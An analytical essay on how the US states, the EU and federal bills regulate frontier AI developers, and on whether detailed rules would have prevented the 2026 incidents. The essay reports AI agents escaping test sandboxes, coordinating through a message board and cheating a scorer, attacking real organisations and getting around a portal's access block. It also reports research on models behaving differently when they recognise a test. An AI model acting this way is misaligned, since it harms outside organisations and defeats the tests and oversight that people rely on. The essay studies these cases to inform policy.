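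New York copied most of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes amendments that brought the Act closer to it. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which means a longer document but does not oblige them to make their models safer. Its most exact safety duty is to report a critical incident within "seventy-two hours", compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting and publication requirements, but the Act does not expressly authorize it to set minimum safeguards.

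Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the first outside check. From 2028, it requires large developers to pay for an annual "independent audit of compliance". The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own framework, and assesses internal controls, such as whether senior staff have real authority over safety. But it doesn't have to decide whether the safeguards are strong enough.

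An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted section does not require them.

Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. A company counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a large company's annual revenue, and bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

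The states' definition of a critical incident also leaves out many near misses. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The main exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

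### What Europe adds

The EU's AI Act requires some paperwork for all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Article 55 sets heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A developer that follows a weak framework can therefore still break the Act.

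The European Commission, through its AI Office, judges whether the measures are adequate. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can call on the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The word "adequate" gives developers little guidance, so the EU has a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign it, and Meta refused. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must persuade the Commission that a different method is adequate.

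The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to examine four risks for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must define in advance how much risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and continue only if the risks are "determined to be acceptable". The developer sets the criteria and makes the first decision, but it must give the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. Normally, it must also use independent evaluators.

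A few of the Code's commitments are exact. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days of a death.

Sorting the main duties by the National Academies' designs shows how heavily lawmakers have relied on management-based rules.

| Law or code | Prescriptive duties | Outcome-based duties | Management-based duties | Who judges adequacy |
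|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish listed facts about each new model; report incidents within 15 days | None | Write, publish and follow a framework; review it every year | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, but report within 72 hours; register with the state | None | The same, "in detail" | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York; hire an auditor every year | None | The same as California | The developer; the auditor checks compliance |
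| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Document adversarial tests; report serious incidents | Adequate cybersecurity, with no figure | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Report within fixed numbers of days | Keep risks within limits the developer sets | Framework, risk analysis and model reports | The developer first, then the Commission |

Nearly all the prescriptive duties concern information. The Illinois audit is a partial exception, but no law in the table requires a specific safeguard, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet, against a specific way a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

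### Does any law require adequate safeguards?

ARI claims that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. This is correct for the three states. Their laws do forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could be fined for praising safeguards it knew to be useless, but not for honestly describing weak ones.

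New York came close to being an exception. The version of the RAISE Act that its governor signed in December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to the summary in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. This duty concerned results, so a developer could have broken it while fully following its own framework. The 2026 amendments repealed that text before it took effect.

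California and New York both kept a weaker version of the idea in their legislative findings. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statement that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". But neither legislature made it a duty that the attorney general could enforce.

ARI was writing about American policy, and the only laws it lists are those of the three states. Its claim would be wrong if it covered Europe, because Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and lets the Commission decide whether they have. But the European duty is very general, so its strength will depend on what the Commission accepts in practice.

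### The federal proposals in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the following proposals by December 2026. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says the White House accord that six companies signed in September is one of the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration prefers.

The most developed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its July text would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo a compliance audit, much as in Illinois. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. These might eventually include real minimum safeguards, although the sponsors call the rule-making power "narrow" in their summary.

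The bill would also require very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire a government-licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

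That test could be lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model produces benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected loss is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion per year

On a simple reading the model passes, because its benefits are twice as large. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and cut the chance to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion a year, but the definition wouldn't require it. The British offshore rule, which requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, almost certainly would. The bill's test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

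Enforcement also has a gap. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or lying about its response, but the section on verifiers lists no penalty for inadequate safeguards or for rejecting the verifier's advice. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives its opinion on whether that is enough. ARI's claim is therefore narrowly right about this bill, but it omits a substantial change. Someone outside the company would have to state in a signed report to the government whether the safeguards were adequate.

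The verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

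The bill would also require reports of any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, which is a clear improvement on the state laws. But the July text would stop states from setting their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary names all three state laws as targets.

OpenAI has endorsed parts of the bill, including independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

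Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them or deploying them after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

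This proposal comes closest to requiring adequate safeguards, and Gottheimer announced it only after ARI had made its claim. The NSA could prescribe exact precautions for one model without Congress writing them into law for every model. It would need enough specialists to do so within 60 days, and several developers might submit models at once. If it had too few staff, it would miss the deadline, which would automatically weaken the safeguard.

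Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require testing, published safety plans and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking the model.

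The harm thresholds match those in the state laws, but the states use them to define the dangers that developers must manage, while Anthropic would use them to limit when the government can intervene. The government could not intervene over a foreseeable $900 million cyberattack that hurt nobody. Baker Botts points out that no incident recently disclosed by a leading developer has caused harm on the scale of the thresholds. But the draft concerns future risk, so the government could intervene before such harm occurred.

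| Proposal | Who would judge the safeguards | Review before release | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A licensed private verifier, for very large developers | No government approval | An order from the Commerce Secretary |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | 30 days, with a possible extension to 60 | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | No government approval | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

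These proposals differ most over who must prove their case when a model's risks are uncertain. If a model's test results were as inconclusive as those from Anthropic's biological tests, the Commerce Department would probably lose in court under Anthropic's draft, and the model would stay on the market. Under ARI's plan, further development or deployment would stop until the dispute was settled. The NSA could recommend precautions without proving that a catastrophe was near.

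Other members of Congress want more prescriptive laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a planned AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Another bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and bills not enacted before the current Congress ends must be reintroduced.

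### Harm before a model reaches any sector

The federal bills concentrate on developers partly because sectoral rules begin too late for some dangers. A medical regulator needs a device with an intended use and a road regulator needs a vehicle, so neither can regulate a general-purpose model in training. Such a model can still cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. A thief could also steal the weights before release, or a model used for research inside the company could sabotage work meant to make its successor safe.

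If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems, health officials can examine the hospital's defences but have no authority over the developer's test. Computer-crime law applies in every industry, but it mainly punishes people who intend to break in.

The frontier laws fill part of this gap. All three states require frameworks to cover internal use, including models that get around oversight. Large developers must also normally send officials a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months. However, the laws require developers to review safeguards when they decide to release a model or use it extensively, and a first training run or a short test could come before either decision.

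The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although signatories to the Code should manage risks throughout a model's life. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would require review only before deployment. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use more fully, because verifiers would assess that use and emergency orders could also halt development.

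### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend heavily on AI, so that the law already applies while a model is in training. They argue that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to tell what a model can do or tends to do, so a law that applies only once a model has a known ability or a particular use would start too late.

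The duties would also cover the company's conduct as a whole. Some important precautions, such as protecting secret training methods and watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems, don't relate to any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products change too quickly for officials to approve each one. They expect such a law to cover five to ten American firms, and they leave open how strict it should be. Its first purpose would be to help the public and officials learn how serious the risks are.

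The existing laws have moved partway towards this. The state laws impose their main duties only on companies with high revenue, and the FRONTIER Act also counts AI spending. But all of them apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A company could spend billions on dangerous research and remain exempt if each of its models stayed below the threshold.

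Supporters of sectoral regulation can reply that most harm from AI occurs where people use it, and that sector regulators know those settings best. A medical regulator knows that nurses may start to ignore a program that raises too many false alarms. An official who supervises developers might never think to ask about this problem, and the developer may not know which hospitals use its model or for what. Sector regulators can also regulate the business using the system, such as by ordering a hospital to keep a doctor in charge of each diagnosis.

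For ordinary harms, this is a strong reply. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept it, since they don't propose their scheme for narrow systems and don't want to abolish rules about use. They warn that rules on use can also burden developers by making customers reluctant to adopt AI. But a hospital regulator's knowledge doesn't help when a model escapes from a test before any hospital has bought it. A regulator of developers would also need a way to learn from sector regulators, because a fault that one hospital reports may affect every bank and school that uses the same model.

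## Whether detailed rules would have stopped the frontier AI incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing entered the computers of Hugging Face, an Australian government agency, and three organisations that Anthropic has not named.

A fairer test of detailed rules considers only those that a drafter could have written in 2025, using failures already published and precautions that developers already took. With hindsight, anyone who has read the investigators' reports can write a rule that would have stopped these incidents. The test also assumes that the firms would have honestly tried to comply. The answers are still judgements, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 under a different law.

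The drafter would have had some evidence. Developers had known for a decade about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its makers did not intend. OpenAI's September 2024 system card for its o1 model, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described a hacking test in which the target machine failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to get the answer.

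By June 2026, many more incidents had been documented. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR warned that companies might have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. But they could download software packages from an internal OpenAI service that was connected to the internet. The agents used this service to leave messages for one another, then found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet through it. They got into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the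 test.

Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate at its offices for a total of six days. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. According to OpenAI, its scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get around, so the extra work gained them nothing.

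The general type of failure closely resembled the o1 case, but the o1 case had nothing like separate agents building a message board and dividing up an attack. One of the investigators titled her account on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the attack surprised a specialist in AI risk, a legislative drafter would be very unlikely to have listed this sequence of events a year earlier.

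A rule could have required isolation without predicting how agents would defeat it. But a ban on internet access during hacking tests would only have matched what OpenAI already intended. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox before using it. A stricter rule might have required that nothing the agents could reach be connected to the internet, so staff would have had to copy in the necessary software beforehand. That would have closed the route the agents took, but they might have found another, since they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

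Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to intervene. A team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test. OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later.

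A rule requiring staff to stop any test in which an agent crosses its network boundary would have left them no choice about whether to continue. But stopping would not have been enough. After the agents' activity crashed the download service on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the outage hadn't understood the significance of the message board. To be useful, the rule would also have needed a condition for restarting, such as a written explanation of how the agents got out and approval from someone outside the team.

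Monitoring might have helped too. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of models in many training runs, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may overstate how much a rule written in 2025 would have helped, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the incident.

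### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs had affected real organisations, including four that affected the same one. The runs were exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

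In four runs, a model couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model uploaded harmful code to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The incidents began in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

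Nobody could have predicted the shared name or the software upload in detail, but leaving a connection open is one of the most common mistakes in computing. Anthropic says carefully checking all internet connections before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A rule could have required that check, and an inspector could have repeated it. Writing such a rule would probably not have required special knowledge of AI.

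Reading samples of the test records would have been a much weaker safeguard. If an auditor had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of missing all six would have been about

(1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 96%

Anthropic also thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly listed which systems they were allowed to attack. A rule requiring such a list would also be easy to follow.

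The rule would have to cover whoever ran the test, because an outside company had built the environment. OpenAI has disclosed separate cases in which its models reached the public internet during tests by outside evaluators. One of those evaluators, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was running hacking exercises with internet access. A complete ban on internet access would have needed an exception for some tests, or made those tests less realistic.

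### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an experimental model a research task, not a hacking test. The model was supposed to use published statistics to answer a question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports the government's account that a Medicare statistics portal blocked the agent from some information and the agent found a way around the block. Officials described the portal as dated and the incident's effect as relatively minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

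A 2025 rule on hacking tests would not have applied to this task. A ban on live internet access during training would have prevented the incident, and OpenAI called that approach responsible in 2026. But lawmakers would have been less likely to adopt such a ban in 2025, when companies were training models to search the web and there was little reason to treat a question about skin medicines as dangerous. Limiting which websites the agent could visit might not have prevented the incident, because a public statistics portal would be an obvious site to allow.

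The clearest failure was late reporting. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct the dates. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't notify Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice.

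The email came 83 days after the breach. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut that delay to 57 days at most, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done. A reporting rule doesn't require a company to look for incidents, so it would have to come with a duty to monitor. The government hadn't found the breach on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the government's investigation would examine why.

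OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to report because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks reporting with partial information is better, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI said in an email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a later statement that the model had retrieved some. A good rule would set a short deadline for the first report and require corrections afterwards.

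### Comparing the three cases

No frontier AI law in force when these incidents happened specifically required the isolation, connection checks or monitoring that might have stopped them. Computer-crime law forbids unauthorised access but barely covers how to run a test. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* discusses how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system gains unauthorised access. The government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken the law when Kwon testified in October.

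The last column contains counterfactual judgements, not findings by the investigators.

| Incident | Type of failure in print by 2025? | Particular pathway in print? | Precaution that failed | Specifically required by a frontier AI law? | Would a plausible 2025 rule have stopped it? (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, on a smaller scale | No | Isolation, monitoring and the response to warnings | No | Possibly; probably if it covered connected services and set conditions for restarting |
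| Anthropic's three breaches | Yes | Open connections were a familiar fault; the later steps were not predicted | Checking the connection | No | Very probably, if someone checked before each set of tests |
| Medicare portal | Yes, in general terms | No | Limits on the agent's online activity, monitoring and prompt reporting | No | Probably not; a reporting rule would have shortened the delay |

Supporters of detailed rules can fairly say that companies already knew the most useful precautions. Companies isolated their tests, monitored some of their models and knew how to report a security breach, but they applied these precautions unevenly because nobody could penalise them for leaving gaps. OpenAI also failed to disclose that its agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki until outside researchers reported it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules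 after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the company then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

Critics can reply that both companies had already meant to isolate their hacking tests, so a law requiring it would have given them no new guidance. No list of forbidden actions would have included what the agents at OpenAI did, which was to use a download service as a message board and combine flaws that its makers didn't know about. Network rules also would not correct a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

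A rule about a boundary can require two independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw is not enough to let an agent out. The critics are right about lists of forbidden actions, but this kind of rule doesn't need one. Engineers in other industries have long used two independent barriers, and OpenAI has since adopted the principle for connections to the internet. For Anthropic's open connection, one properly checked barrier would probably have been enough.

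The incidents also give little support to management-based rules, the critics' usual alternative. These rules rely on a company to notice problems and respond sensibly, but OpenAI's staff noticed several of the problems and misjudged them. A regulator reviewing OpenAI's safety case might have asked what else the download service could reach. But a safety case for Anthropic's tests would probably have stated that the models had no internet access, and a reviewer who read only the document would have believed it.

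### When a model recognises the test

Many proposed rules would require a model to pass a safety test before its developer continues. This assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Since 2025, researchers have found growing evidence of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were tests. Given a random test and a random real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models were better at spotting tests that involved acting as an agent than tests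 that were only conversations, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test than showing that they can identify one when asked. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

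By early 2026, models' ability to recognize tests was hindering outside testers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that Apollo Research found no clear cases of severe misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much more without substantial further experiments. A law requiring Apollo's verdict before release would have needed a provision for cases where Apollo couldn't reach one.

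The effect on a numerical rule can be large. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean trials would normally support a failure rate below about 0.3%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model recognises 900 of the trials and behaves well in those only because it recognises them. The other 100 trials are the only useful evidence, and they support a much weaker limit:

3 ÷ 100 = 3%

The true failure rate could be ten times the apparent limit. Even the 3% figure is unreliable if the tester doesn't know how many trials the model recognised as tests. If the model recognised all of them, running more trials would not help.

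In the Anthropic incidents, models made the opposite mistake and took the real world for a test. Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading its harmful software would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but continued. The newest model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these six runs, which were not a controlled experiment.

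These cases point to a drawback of making tests more realistic so that models don't recognise them. The added realism removes some of the clues a model could use to notice that it has left the test, so more realistic tests need better isolation.

Publishing an exact test in a law could also make its results less reliable. Once the agents in the Hugging Face case had reached the internet, some of them read the research paper and computer code behind their test to find out how it would score them. A developer could train a model on a published test, on purpose or by accident. Regulators could keep some questions secret and replace them often, but the rules would then lose some of the certainty that makes detailed rules attractive.

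Safety cases have the same weakness when they rely on the same tests. If a developer argues that its model is safe because it behaved well in 10,000 trials, the regulator has to ask whether the model detected that it was being tested. Unlike a simple pass mark, a safety case gives the developer a place to address that question, for example by showing that the model behaves the same way when researchers suppress its internal signs of recognising a test. But explaining the problem in a safety case doesn't make the model safer if neither the developer nor the regulator can determine whether it detected the tests.

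Test conditions matter even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the systems around it. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. Under a rule that required tests only of the public product, a model could therefore have passed despite being far more dangerous in OpenAI's own laboratory.

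Car regulators have also dealt with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. European regulators added emissions tests on real roads. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use, which produces better evidence but catches some failures only after they happen.

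Rules about equipment avoid much of this difficulty. A model can behave well because it recognises a test, but an inspector can check whether a machine has a route to the internet without running the model, and can ask human experts to try to break out. These checks would not reveal every flaw that a more capable model might find, but their results wouldn't depend on how the model behaved.
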